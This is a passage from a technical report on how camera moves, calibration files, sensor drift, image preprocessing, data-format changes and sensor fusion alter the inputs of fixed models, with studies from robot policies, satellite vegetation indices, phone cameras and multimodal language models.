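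A few models take the calibration as an input. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for robot arms that attaches six numbers to every pixel, alongside its three colour values. Three of the six give the direction of the ray of light that reaches the pixel, and the other three give the cross product of the camera's position and that direction. The intrinsics fix the ray's direction relative to the camera, and the extrinsics convert it to workspace coordinates and supply the camera's position. A new calibration file therefore changes the model's input even when the picture is identical.

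### A turned camera and a longer lens

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns sideways by 0.5 degrees and the system still uses the old extrinsics. A point near the image centre moves by 1,000 × tan 0.5°, or 8.7 pixels. At 50 m, the software places it 50 × tan 0.5°, or 0.44 m, to the side of its true position. With an error of 2 degrees, the point moves 35 pixels and its position is off by 1.75 m. That is half the width of a typical motorway lane, so a car in the middle of the next lane would appear to be driving on the line.

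A detector may notice nothing. A car 1.8 m wide is 36 pixels wide at 50 m, and the detector finds it as easily 8.7 pixels further to the left, because cars appeared all over the image in training. If an engineer tests the turned camera on newly labelled images and scores only the boxes drawn in them, the result may be as good as before, although every position on the road is wrong. (The same error also breaks the match between camera pixels and LiDAR points in systems that combine the two.)

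If a camera instead slides 5 cm sideways without turning, the software misplaces every object by 5 cm, regardless of distance. In the image, that error is 1 pixel for an object 50 m away and 50 pixels for an object 1 m away. A 5 cm error is usually tolerable for a car but not for a robot arm reaching for a test tube.

The focal length affects distance. A system that knows a car is 1.5 m high can estimate how far away it is from its height h in the image:

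Z = f × 1.5 / h

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 30 pixels high, Z is 50 m. A lens with a focal length of 1,200 pixels makes the same car 36 pixels high, and a model that still uses 1,000 places it at 41.7 m. The table also shows the results when the correct new calibration file is loaded, and when a new file is loaded by mistake but the lens hasn't changed.

| Situation | True focal length | Focal length in the file | Height in the image | Computed distance |
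|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 pixels | 50 m |
| New lens, old file | 1,200 | 1,000 | 36 pixels | 41.7 m |
| New lens, correct file | 1,200 | 1,200 | 36 pixels | 50 m |
| Old lens, wrong file | 1,000 | 1,200 | 30 pixels | 60 m |

The last row is the most dangerous, since the system believes it has 10 m more room than it does.

The correct file helps only if the software computes distance with this formula. A neural network that estimates distance directly, and was trained only on images from the 1,000-pixel lens, has learned that a car 36 pixels high is 41.7 m away. The old focal length is built into its weights, so the new file doesn't change its estimate. Before approving a new lens, someone has to find out which parts of the system read calibration values from the file and which learned those values in training.

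### Why the correct calibration may not be enough

Calibration can correct the coordinates of a sensor's data, but it can't restore the sensor's old view. Suppose a fleet operator mounts a roof LiDAR 0.3 m higher. With the old calibration file, the road appears 0.3 m too low, and the correct file fixes this. But the raised sensor now sees over cars that used to block its view, and its beams hit different parts of every vehicle, so the point cloud still differs from the training data. Tanaka and colleagues found that a detector's performance on buses collapsed when they moved it from roof-mounted sensors to ones lower on the vehicle, which may be an effect of this kind. In the Released-to-Real study, a detector scored only 0.041 mAP even with correct calibration.

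When a camera moves, software that computes positions needs a new calibration file, but the file is weak evidence that a model will work from the new viewpoint. Measuring how much performance is still lost requires moving real or simulated cameras and running the model, as several groups working on robot arms did in 2026.

### Moving a robot's camera before or during a task

Their tests use *policies*, models that take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and return the next movements. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran each of three policies on 1,000 simulated tabletop cases under three conditions, for a total of 9,000 runs. The camera either kept its original view, moved before the policy received its first image, or moved during the task, when the gripper first came within 18 cm of a designated object. The starting positions, random seed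 and weights were the same across the three conditions. When the camera moved mid-task, the simulator also replayed the policy's exact movements from the original-view run up to that point.

| Policy | Original view | Moved before the task | Moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| pi-0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA and HiMem-WAM start from similar success rates, but the same change of view makes X-VLA almost useless and barely affects HiMem-WAM. X-VLA is an extreme case, because it is the only one of the 14 policies in the wider benchmark that suffered more from a camera shift than from any of the other seven disturbances, such as moving the target or adding noise.

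Because X-VLA's result was so close to zero, Zhang and colleagues repeated its runs with smaller shifts. At half the full shift, X-VLA succeeded in 7.0% of cases when the camera moved before the task and in 29.1% when it moved during the task. At a quarter of the full shift, the figures were 36.0% and 51.7%. Even the quarter shift reduced the policy's successes by nearly half when the camera moved before the task.

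Moving the camera during the task does less damage than moving it beforehand because the robot has already made progress with the original view. The gripper's paths support this explanation. In 106 cases with the full shift, X-VLA succeeded both with the original view and when the camera moved mid-task, but failed when it moved beforehand. In 74 of these, the gripper never got within 18 cm of the object in the failed run. With the quarter shift, this was true of only 18 of 189 such cases, and the robot usually reached the object and then failed at close range.

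An accidental knock during work resembles the mid-task move. Remounting the camera overnight resembles the move before the task, which had the worse result for all three policies. Testing a remount by nudging the camera while the robot is working would therefore probably underestimate its effect.

HiMem-WAM also shows that an average success rate can miss changes in individual cases. Its success rate rose from 72.5% to 72.6% when the camera moved mid-task, but 66 cases went from success to failure and 67 went from failure to success, a flip rate of 13.3%. Some of these flips were probably marginal grasps that any small disturbance could have changed. Still, an operator who depends on one task can't infer from the stable average that the task still works.

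The benchmark's camera shift changes the position, sideways angle and field of view together, so the results don't show which of these changes lowers performance. The original-view runs also include some variation, because the cases come from two older benchmarks that already vary the lighting, the objects and sometimes the viewpoint. The size of the effect depends heavily on the particular shift. The camera cases use two preset versions, and pi-0.5's success rate differed by 35.6 points between them, though each version used different cases.

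### Unseen camera positions in simulation and on real robots

Han and colleagues tested Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5 model as a baseline for their own. They trained it on four fixed camera views, then moved the cameras around the workspace by up to 90 degrees to either side. They also changed the distance by up to 20% and varied the height of the view, but kept the cameras pointed at the centre of the workspace. In simulation, with 100 trials on each of 16 tasks, pi-0.5's success rate fell from 48.9% to 32.9%. On a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials on each of three tasks, it fell from 41.7% to 13.3%.

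Results again varied widely around the average. In simulation, success at stacking three blocks fell from 43% to 5%, while success at opening a laptop fell only from 90% to 82%. On the real robot, success at stacking cubes fell from 55% to 5%. Pi-0.5 never managed to insert a test tube, even with the original cameras, so success on that task could not fall. Tasks that require precise placement seem to be affected most. This fits the geometry, because at a distance of 1 m, an error of 2 degrees displaces a point by 3.5 cm, which is enough to miss a small cube but not a laptop lid.

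Most of these shifts are larger than an accidental knock would cause. In simulation, pi-0.5 scored 43.4% when Han and colleagues limited the sideways movement to 30 degrees, and 30.1% when the movement exceeded 60 degrees.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found a much steeper fall. In their simulation, a version of pi-0.5 trained with a single camera position succeeded in 91.1% of trials with the camera in that position and in 16.8% with it shifted. They had switched off the robot's wrist camera, which normally gives the policy a second view that stays reliable when the scene camera moves. Their result is therefore closer to the effect of the moved camera alone, but the success rate may fall much less on a robot with a working wrist camera.

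Success also varied with the kind of shift. It was 1.1% when the camera's distance or the scale of its image changed, 13.2% when the camera moved around the scene, and 45.7% when only its orientation changed. The shifts weren't equal in size, so the figures don't strictly rank them. But a policy that judges distance from the apparent size of objects would fail this way when the scale changes, as the driving model did with the wrong focal length.

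Huang and colleagues used a real robot to train a policy on three camera positions at once and test it on three tasks. The table lists this result next to those for pi-0.5.

| Test | Setting | Familiar view | New view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, camera moved before the task | Simulated | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| Han and colleagues | Simulated | 48.9% | 32.9% |
| Han and colleagues | Real robot | 41.7% (25 of 60) | 13.3% (8 of 60) |
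| Huang and colleagues, one training camera, no wrist view | Simulated | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, three training cameras, no wrist view | Real robot | 88.9% (80 of 90) | 53.3% (48 of 90) |

Performance fell in all five tests, by 16 to 74 points. The tests differ in their tasks, training and shifts, so none of these figures is a good forecast for another robot. The two real-robot tests are small, but their losses are too large to be chance, so the problem also occurs outside simulators.

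A likely cause is too few viewpoints in the training data. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) reports that many large robot datasets show each scene from only one or two external cameras. Such data does not train a policy to distinguish features of the scene from effects of the camera's position.

More varied training helps with some kinds of camera move, but not all. Huang and colleagues also trained policies to produce the same movement from two different views of the same moment. On the real robot, this raised success at the new positions from 48 to 67 out of 90. In a further simulated test, they left part of the range of camera positions out of training. The method then did better than ordinary training at unfamiliar sideways angles, distances and orientations. It did worse at an unfamiliar height, although its training had included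 a smaller change in height. A supplier's evidence that a policy tolerates a camera moved sideways therefore doesn't show that it tolerates a camera mounted higher.

Some failures occur because the camera can't see what the model needs, and no calibration file or training method can supply the missing information. In the hardest real-world task, taking headphones off a stand, even the better policy failed in 16 of 30 attempts at the new camera positions. Huang and colleagues report that some of these views hide the thin headband at the moment of contact.

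### Supplying the right calibration, or the wrong one

Han and colleagues' own model, which receives the correct calibration for every camera, performed about as well after the camera moves that made pi-0.5 fail. Its success rate went from 53.4% to 52.6% in simulation and from 53.3% to 58.3% on the real robot. The real-robot increase is 3 successes in 60 trials and is probably due to chance.

The experiment doesn't establish that giving a model the positions of its cameras solves the problem, because the model also differs from pi-0.5 in its training. It learned to predict how a scene looks from other positions, using changing subsets of cameras, including the moving ones on the robot's wrists. Without that sampling of viewpoints, its score at unseen positions in simulation was 48.8% instead of 52.6%. Han and colleagues don't report a version with the same training but no calibration input,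 which would separate the effect of calibration from that of training.

Their test of wrong calibration gives a further reason for doubt. In simulation, they kept the cameras in place and added random errors to the extrinsics given to the model, as if it had loaded a bad calibration file. With errors of typically 2 cm and 2 degrees along each axis, success fell from 52.6% to 52.1%. With 5 cm and 5 degrees, it fell to 50.4%. Even the larger drop could be due to chance at this number of trials. By comparison, if software computed an object's position from the same file, a 5-degree error would put the result off by 8.7 cm at a distance of 1 m.

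This tolerance helps anyone who has to maintain such a robot, but it also suggests that the model doesn't depend much on the exact extrinsics. The model still receives the ordinary images alongside the calibrated representation of the scene, and those images may be enough when the cameras haven't moved. Han and colleagues tested large camera moves with correct calibration files and small file errors with unmoved cameras, but they didn't test the most common accident, in which a camera moves a long way and the file still describes its old position. In that case, a model that takes calibration as an input receives an image and rays that contradict each other.

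### When readings drift

Sensors also change without anyone touching them. Lenses get dirty, light detectors lose sensitivity, and gas sensor surfaces age. If a detector loses 1% of its sensitivity each year and the gain in its radiometric calibration stays the same, the reported brightness falls by about 1% a year. Nobody receives an update notice, and the readings change little from month to month.

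A satellite instrument provides a well-documented case. NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites carry the same type of camera, MODIS, which researchers use to monitor vegetation. A common measure is the NDVI, calculated from the reflected near-infrared light N and red light R:

NDVI = (N − R) / (N + R)

Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so dense vegetation has a high NDVI. If near-infrared reflectance is 0.40 and red reflectance is 0.10, the NDVI is 0.600. If the red reading is 5% too high, the NDVI falls to 0.584, even though the plants haven't changed.

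Wang, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of sensor degradation on the MODIS NDVI time series*, traced a false decline of this kind to Terra's blue band. The NDVI formula doesn't include the blue band, but the processing software uses it to estimate haze and correct the other bands, so an ageing blue detector distorts the red reading. In their simulations, this lowered the NDVI by 0.001 to 0.004 a year. The real data fit this explanation. From 2002 to 2010, Terra's data showed apparent vegetation loss across 17.4% of North America, while Aqua's showed it across only 6.7%. This comparison is strong evidence because a real change in the plants would have appeared in the data from both instruments.

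NASA later revised Terra's calibration and reprocessed the archive. This improved the data for scientists studying vegetation, but for a fixed model trained on the old data, it was one more change to the input.

Suppose a model classifies fields as healthy or stressed, and the true boundary is an NDVI of 0.30. When its developers collected the training data, drift had lowered every reading by 0.03. The labels came from field visits and were correct, so training placed the boundary at a reading of 0.27. The model classifies every field correctly while the drift stays at 0.03. Recalibration makes the readings more accurate but the model's decisions worse, because a stressed field with a true NDVI of 0.28 now gives a reading of 0.28, which the model classifies as healthy.

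In general, what matters to the model is the difference between the drift now and the drift in its training data. Call these d_now and d_train. Before recalibration, the readings are lower than the model expects by d_now − d_train. Recalibration removes d_now, and the readings are then higher than the model expects by d_train. If the drift was 0.03 in training and is 0.04 today, recalibration increases the mismatch from 0.01 to 0.03. If the developers trained the model on data from a new sensor, with no drift at all, recalibration removes the whole mismatch of 0.04. The same maintenance job can therefore harm one model and repair another that uses the same sensor. (This is arithmetic under the assumption of a constant offset. The satellite study measured false trends in the data and did not test a trained model.)

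Geometric calibration can have the same effect. If every car in a fleet had a yaw error of 0.5 degrees in its calibration file while the developers collected training data, and the correct positions came from another source, the model may have learned to compensate for the error. If it did, correcting the file shifts the model's position estimates away from the correct positions, by 0.44 m at a distance of 50 m.

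An operator who has kept the raw readings can test a new calibration file on them, just as they can test new processing software. But testing a moved or replaced sensor requires new recordings.

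## Changing resolution, image processing or data format

If only the processing P changes in output = M(P(S(w), c)), researchers can test the change on stored raw readings and isolate a single step, such as the resizing method. In such tests, changing software usually lowers accuracy by a point or two but changes many more individual decisions than that suggests. Mistakes about units or scale can do much more damage.

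### From raw readings to model input

The *image signal processor* (ISP) turns raw camera readings into a finished image. Each manufacturer chooses its own methods for steps such as colour reconstruction and noise removal. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, point out that many phone makers buy ISP chips from other companies, so two phones with similar cameras can produce very different photos. What counts as "raw" also varies, because a phone may apply some of the ISP's steps before saving a raw file.

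JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, and a quality setting controls how much. The JPEG standard doesn't define this setting, so quality 85 in one program may discard more than quality 85 in another. Programs also differ in their default quality and in whether they keep colour at full resolution. A software upgrade can therefore change the pixels in every image without changing the file format.

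Decoding turns the file back into pixels. JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, which the decoder adds up. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, explains that some libraries use a faster approximation of this calculation. The common libraries OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg can therefore return slightly different pixels from the same file. PNG files don't have this problem, because the format is lossless.

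Colour conversion is necessary because video hardware often stores brightness separately from colour. The NV12 format keeps 8 bits of brightness for every pixel but shares two 8-bit colour values among four pixels. It needs 8 + 16/4 = 12 bits per pixel instead of the usual 24, but converting an image to NV12 and back blurs its colours at the edges. Converters can also use different ranges of values. Many video formats store black as 16 and white as 235, and software that doesn't rescale these values to 0 and 255 produces a washed-out image. A more basic mistake is to swap red and blue, which is easy to do because OpenCV returns the channels in the order blue, green, red and Pillow returns them in the order red, green, blue.

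Resizing methods with the same name can give very different results. Suppose a row of pixels repeats the values 0, 0, 0, 200, and software shrinks it to a quarter of its length. OpenCV's bilinear method averages the two old pixels nearest to the centre of each new one. Both are 0, so the bright pixels disappear. Pillow's bilinear method averages over a wider area when it shrinks an image, so it returns 50 everywhere except near the ends of the row.

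An instruction to resize a 1,920 × 1,080 image to 224 × 224 pixels is also ambiguous. Suppose a pedestrian in the original is 150 pixels wide and 400 tall. If the software squeezes the whole image into the square, the pedestrian becomes 18 pixels wide and 83 tall, which is unnaturally thin. If it shrinks the image evenly and crops the sides, the pedestrian is 31 by 83 pixels, but the crop removes 44% of the scene. If it shrinks the image further and pads the top and bottom, the whole scene fits, but the pedestrian is only 18 by 47 pixels.

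The number format determines how many brightness levels an image keeps. A medical image may have 4,096 levels, but many models take 256. To convert it, one program may divide every value by 16, while another may stretch the range between each image's darkest and brightest pixels, so that a bright metal clip in one corner darkens everything else. Software can also misread 16-bit values by treating them as signed, which turns 40,000 into −25,536.

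Scaling comes last. A common recipe divides each pixel value by 255, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. For the red channel these are usually 0.485 and 0.229. A pixel of 128 then becomes

(128 / 255 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 0.07

If the software skips the division by 255, the result is

(128 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 557

Correctly scaled values lie between −2.12 and 2.25, so 557 is far outside anything in the training data, and the output will probably be obvious nonsense. The mistake is harder to notice when someone uses another equally common recipe, which maps pixel values to the range −1 to 1. White then becomes 1 instead of 2.25, and the image has less than half the contrast that the model saw in training. The model may still return plausible but worse answers.

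### One model on five phones

Cidon and colleagues describe their experiment as the first systematic study of this problem on real phones. They mounted five phones, ranging from a Samsung Galaxy S10 to a Motorola Moto G5, in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. Each phone photographed the same on-screen pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, from a collection of 1,537. A single MobileNetV2, a small image classifier with fixed weights, then labelled the photos, and the researchers checked the labels by hand.

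Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on all the phones, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the model was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share the model's *instability*. An app developer who looked only at accuracy could have missed it and treated the phones as nearly interchangeable.

Their definition of instability leaves out pictures that the model gets wrong in every setting, even if the wrong answers differ. If the model labels a backpack "pillow" on one phone and "bonnet" on another, the picture doesn't count as unstable. When two input chains are compared, instability therefore can't be higher than the flip rate. With five phones, however, a single odd result can make a picture unstable, so 14% to 17% probably overestimates the instability from replacing one phone with another.

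Some of this instability would occur without any change of phone. An untouched Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, and the model labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Repeated photos from one phone produced much less instability than photos from different phones, but a measured flip rate still overstates the effect of a change unless someone also measures how often decisions flip when nothing has changed.

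To look for causes, the researchers used raw photos from the Galaxy S10 and an iPhone XR, the only two of the phones that could save them, and varied one processing step at a time.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Simulated ISP (ImageMagick, Adobe Photoshop) | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |

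Reducing the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 cut the average file from 3.05 to 0.25 megabytes, and accuracy rose by half a percentage point. The change would have passed an accuracy test, although for one picture in 13 the model was right at one quality setting and wrong at another.

Because there were only two simulated ISPs, the changes in each direction can be calculated. Accuracy was 4.79 points lower with Photoshop than with ImageMagick, and 14.11% of the pictures were classified correctly with one but not the other. Switching from ImageMagick to Photoshop therefore made about 9.5% of the pictures newly wrong and about 4.7% newly right.

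Cidon and colleagues provide strong evidence that a change of ISP or compression can flip decisions, but one of their tests casts doubt on their conclusion that image processing causes most of the instability between phones. They converted raw files from both phones to PNG with the same software, which should have removed most differences in ISP and compression, yet instability fell by only 11.5% relative to its previous level. The remaining instability may come from lenses, sensors, random noise or processing that happened before the phones saved their raw files.

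Processors and operating systems hardly mattered. When five other phones classified the same stored JPEG files, instability was 0.64%. A Huawei and a Xiaomi phone gave identical classifications, as did the other three phones, and the decoded pixels differed between the same two groups. With PNG files, all five phones agreed. The small difference therefore came from JPEG decoding rather than the chips.

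On most unstable pictures, the model's confidence was low both when its answer was right and when it was wrong. This fits the toy model from the start of the report, where only inputs close to the threshold flip. But on a noticeable group of photos, confidence was very high with one phone and low with another. An operator who rechecks only the uncertain cases after a change could miss some of these.

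### Decoders, resizing methods and colour modes

*SysNoise* covers more models and tasks, but it reports only changes in average performance. The researchers trained each model with one set of software, then changed the software and kept the weights fixed. They used four decoders, 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV, and a conversion from RGB to a brightness-and-colour format and back.

The table shows the losses in points for selected models. The first four classify images, Faster R-CNN detects objects, and DeepLabV3 labels every pixel. For resizing, the worst case is in brackets.

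| Model | Original score | Decoder | Resizing | Colour mode | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 9.97 |
| MobileNetV2-1.4 | 75.84 | 1.01 | 1.65 (2.15) | 0.10 | 5.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 3.95 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.32 | 0.18 | 0.42 (1.76) | 1.21 | 4.93 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.36 | 0.02 | 1.12 (3.15) | 0.10 | 10.67 |
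| DeepLabV3 | 78.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.02 | 4.51 |

The last column includes the effects of both preprocessing and changes in how the software runs the model, such as lower numerical precision or a different rounding rule in a pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the network's internal image). For the detector, it also includes a change in how the software calculates the final boxes.

For MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, preprocessing accounts for nearly all of the loss. Its worst losses from decoding, resizing and colour add up to 9.93 points, and lower precision adds only 0.04. For Faster R-CNN, the corresponding preprocessing losses add up to about 3.3 points, while losses from separate changes to its pooling, internal enlargement and box calculation add up to 7.2. For DeepLabV3, preprocessing lowers the score by less than a tenth of a point, while the pooling change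 alone lowers it by 4.02. These sums are a rough guide, because some losses overlap when they occur together and others reinforce each other. Of the two largest headline losses in *SysNoise*, 9.97 points for classification and 10.67 for detection, only the classification loss comes mainly from changes to the input.

Larger models in the same family usually lost less. With decoder changes, the smallest ResNet lost 1.98 points and the largest lost 0.68. The type of network also matters. With the colour conversion, convolutional networks, the older design, lost at most 0.26 points, whereas five of the six transformers lost 0.8 or more. A colour change that was harmless for one model may therefore be worth retesting on its successor.

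A further test used several versions of a ResNet-50, each trained with one resizing method and then run with the other methods. "Nearest" in the table means the software copies the closest original pixel without averaging.

| Method in training | Accuracy with Pillow bilinear | With OpenCV bilinear | With Pillow nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
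| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 |

Replacing Pillow's bilinear method with OpenCV's lowers the model's score by 1.2 points, even though the setting has the same name. The model trained on Pillow's nearest method loses 1.1 points when switched to Pillow's bilinear method but nothing when switched to OpenCV's. This matches the stripes example, in which OpenCV's version did not average over a wide area. The loss also depends on the direction of the change. Switching from Pillow's bilinear method to its nearest method lowers the score by 4.4 points, four times as much as the reverse.

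Training on a random mixture of methods kept accuracy between 75.8 and 76.4 with all six methods tested. Anyone approving a new image library can ask the model's supplier whether training included a similar mixture. If it didn't, a small loss of accuracy still gives little assurance that the change is safe, because *SysNoise* doesn't count how many predictions flip.

### Multimodal language models

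Multimodal language models answer questions about images as well as text. Their preprocessing divides an image into small patches, which the model converts into tokens, the units it processes. Some models take images at close to their original resolution, while others cut them into fixed-size tiles.

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether such models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. The model received the document either as text or as an image of the same text. Let F_image and F_text be the shares of questions on which it gave the document's answer in all three attempts. The measure of preference is

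G = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text)

so a positive G means that the model follows images more often than text.

With its own preprocessing, the open model Qwen2.5-VL had a G of 9.71, which means it followed the image version about 1.2 times as often as the text version. The researchers then kept its weights but prepared the images in the style of another model, LLaVA, which uses views of 336 × 336 pixels. G fell to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92, and Qwen2.5-VL now followed the image version less than half as often as the text version.

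Lee and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's reliance on images and text. A simpler explanation may be that the new preprocessing made the words in the image harder to read. The text version of the document doesn't go through image preprocessing, so F_text should have stayed the same. If so, the change in G means F_image fell by about 62%, as expected if many of the documents had become illegible. Under either explanation, the model now often fails to use a document it used before, and the operator may see only a fluent answer.

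In the reverse test, resizing images by Qwen's rule before giving them to LLaVA moved LLaVA's G only from −34.92 to −30.91. But this was a milder change, because LLaVA's own preprocessing still ran after the resizing, so the difference between the two results is only weak evidence that LLaVA is more robust.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested resolution more directly in *Res-Bench*. They took 1,200 questions about images and shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 1,344 down to 112 pixels on the longer side. The table gives the accuracy of four of the eight models.

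| Model | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 896 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 51.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 53.8% |

Reducing image size from 1,344 to 896 pixels lowered these models' average scores by at most 2 points, and reducing it to 448 lowered them by 2 to 7. These averages combine very different tasks. In a straight-line fit to the results, accuracy at reading text rose from about 30% at 112 pixels to 76% at 1,344, while accuracy at judging the overall scene rose only from 72% to 74%. A company that shrinks uploads to save bandwidth could therefore have no problem with holiday photos but a serious problem with invoices. No model can read letters that resizing has erased, but newer models may have different limits from these,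 which all date from 2025 or earlier.

Changing an image's size can affect accuracy even when the visible content stays the same. Li and colleagues added blank borders to 448-pixel images. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.3% when the padded image measured 896 pixels, but fell to 52.5% at 1,344. A larger image produces more tokens, which may affect how the model distributes its attention. However, the gain is only about 25 questions out of 1,200, so part of it may be chance.

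Enlarging the images with an AI upscaler helped slightly more, raising accuracy from 53.2% to 55.8% at 896 pixels. Original images of that size gave 59.8%, so the upscaler recovered less than half of the loss.

Compression can also change which model looks best. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models at four JPEG settings. On a test of which marked point in a photo is closer to the camera, the ranking changed considerably between settings. On MME, a more general benchmark, only one pair of models changed places. Judging depth probably depends more on fine detail, but the depth test also has only about 100 questions, so one or two changed answers can reverse the order of two models. The result is a good reason to choose one compression setting before comparing suppliers, but it is weak evidence of how much compression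 reduces accuracy.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images look for faint pixel traces, which resizing can destroy or exaggerate. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested one that passes an image through the compression network of an image generator and measures how closely the copy matches the original. The match tends to be closer for AI-generated images. The test used 800 real images and 100 generated images from each of seven generators.

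The researchers used the same detector on images prepared in two ways. They either resized the shorter side to 512 pixels and cropped the centre, or cropped the centre at the original resolution.

| Source of the fake images | AUC after resizing | AUC at original resolution |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.911 | 0.528 |
| Midjourney | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| All seven generators | 0.825 | 0.785 |

Skipping the resizing step lowers the detector's AUC for BigGAN by 0.38, from good to barely better than guessing, but makes the detector almost perfect for Midjourney. The overall AUC falls by only 0.04, so anyone checking only that number would miss both effects. With 100 fakes per generator, small differences could be due to chance, but 0.38 is far too large for that. A new threshold can't fix the BigGAN result because the ranking itself is poor.

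File format can also distort test results. In the original benchmark, the real images came from JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs, so further compression affected the two groups differently. For one version of the detector, heavy JPEG compression appeared to improve detection, raising the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. When Zhou and Wang saved every image as a JPEG of the same quality before applying the heavy compression, the improvement halved, and nearly all of what remained came from BigGAN. A comparison of old and new image processing can be distorted in the same way if the positive and negative cases have different file histories.

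### An offset in satellite data

In 2022, the European Space Agency (ESA) changed how its Sentinel-2 satellite images encode reflectance, the fraction of light the ground reflects, which the satellites measure in several bands. The files store each reflectance as a whole number. Before the change, software divided this number by 10,000, so 500 meant a reflectance of 0.05.

According to ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products*, files from version 04.00 of the processing software, which ESA introduced on 25 January 2022, include an additional offset. The metadata gives it as −1,000 for all bands initially. As a thread on ESA's user forum, *Reflecatance value == 0 in S2 L2A*, explains, software has to add this number before it divides:

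reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000

A stored value of 0 still means "no data". The offset was added so that the format could store negative readings, which noise can produce over very dark surfaces. The forum notice *[INFO] Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products* explains that the old format cut these readings off and lost information.

Suppose a field reflects 0.05 of red light and 0.30 of near-infrared light. The new file stores these values as 1,500 and 4,000. The table shows how the NDVI, the vegetation index from the MODIS case, changes if the software mishandles the offset.

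| Handling of the new file | Red | Near infrared | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Offset ignored | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 subtracted twice | −0.05 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 subtracted twice, negative values set to 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A range check would catch an NDVI of 1.67, which is impossible for real reflectances, but not one of 0.45, which is ordinary for thinner vegetation. A model that monitors crops could then report damage to a healthy field.

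Moving the model's threshold wouldn't solve this, because the error is larger for darker fields. Ignoring the offset leaves the difference between the two bands unchanged but adds 0.2 to their sum, which is the denominator of the index. A shaded field with reflectances of 0.02 and 0.12 also has a true NDVI of 0.71, but ignoring the offset gives 0.29, compared with 0.45 for the earlier field. Subtracting 1,000 from the stored values before calculating the index corrects both fields exactly.

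Users ran into this error. De Sancts asked on the ESA forum about strange NDVI values, and another user identified the offset as the cause. A third had also seen low values and corrected them by subtracting 1,000 from the red and near-infrared bands. Before the change, Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* had warned of a high risk to users' processing, so an operator who read supplier notices could have prepared.

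Whether the change reached a particular model also depended on where its operator got the data. The commercial service Sentinel Hub announced in *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat* that it would handle the offset itself for users who requested reflectance. This protects those users, but anyone whose own software also applies the correction risks subtracting the offset twice. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a user asks whether another tool subtracts the offset from files that the supplier has already corrected. The capture date isn't enough to tell whether an image contains the offset, because old images reprocessed with the new version contain it too. The software has to check the metadata and account for any correction the supplier has already made.

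Even with correct handling, the new files differ slightly from those an older model was trained on, because they may contain negative reflectances, which the old format didn't allow. Sentinel Hub offers a setting that makes new values comparable with old ones and, as *Sentinel-2 processing baseline 4 changes* notes, sets negative values to zero. This discards information that ESA changed the format to preserve, but it gives the fixed model inputs closer to its training data.

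## Changing how sensors are combined

In a system with both a camera and a LiDAR, the input chain includes a fusion step, F:

output = M(F(x_camera, x_LiDAR))

where each x stands for the processed data from one sensor. F also depends on the position of each sensor relative to the other and on the time at which each recorded its data. A change to F can therefore alter the model's input even if an engineer checks both sensors separately and finds nothing wrong.

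### Raw data, features and decisions

*Raw-data fusion* combines the sensor readings themselves. For example, software can give each LiDAR point the colour of the camera pixel that shows the same spot. The fixed model then receives a point cloud with three coordinates and three colour values per point.

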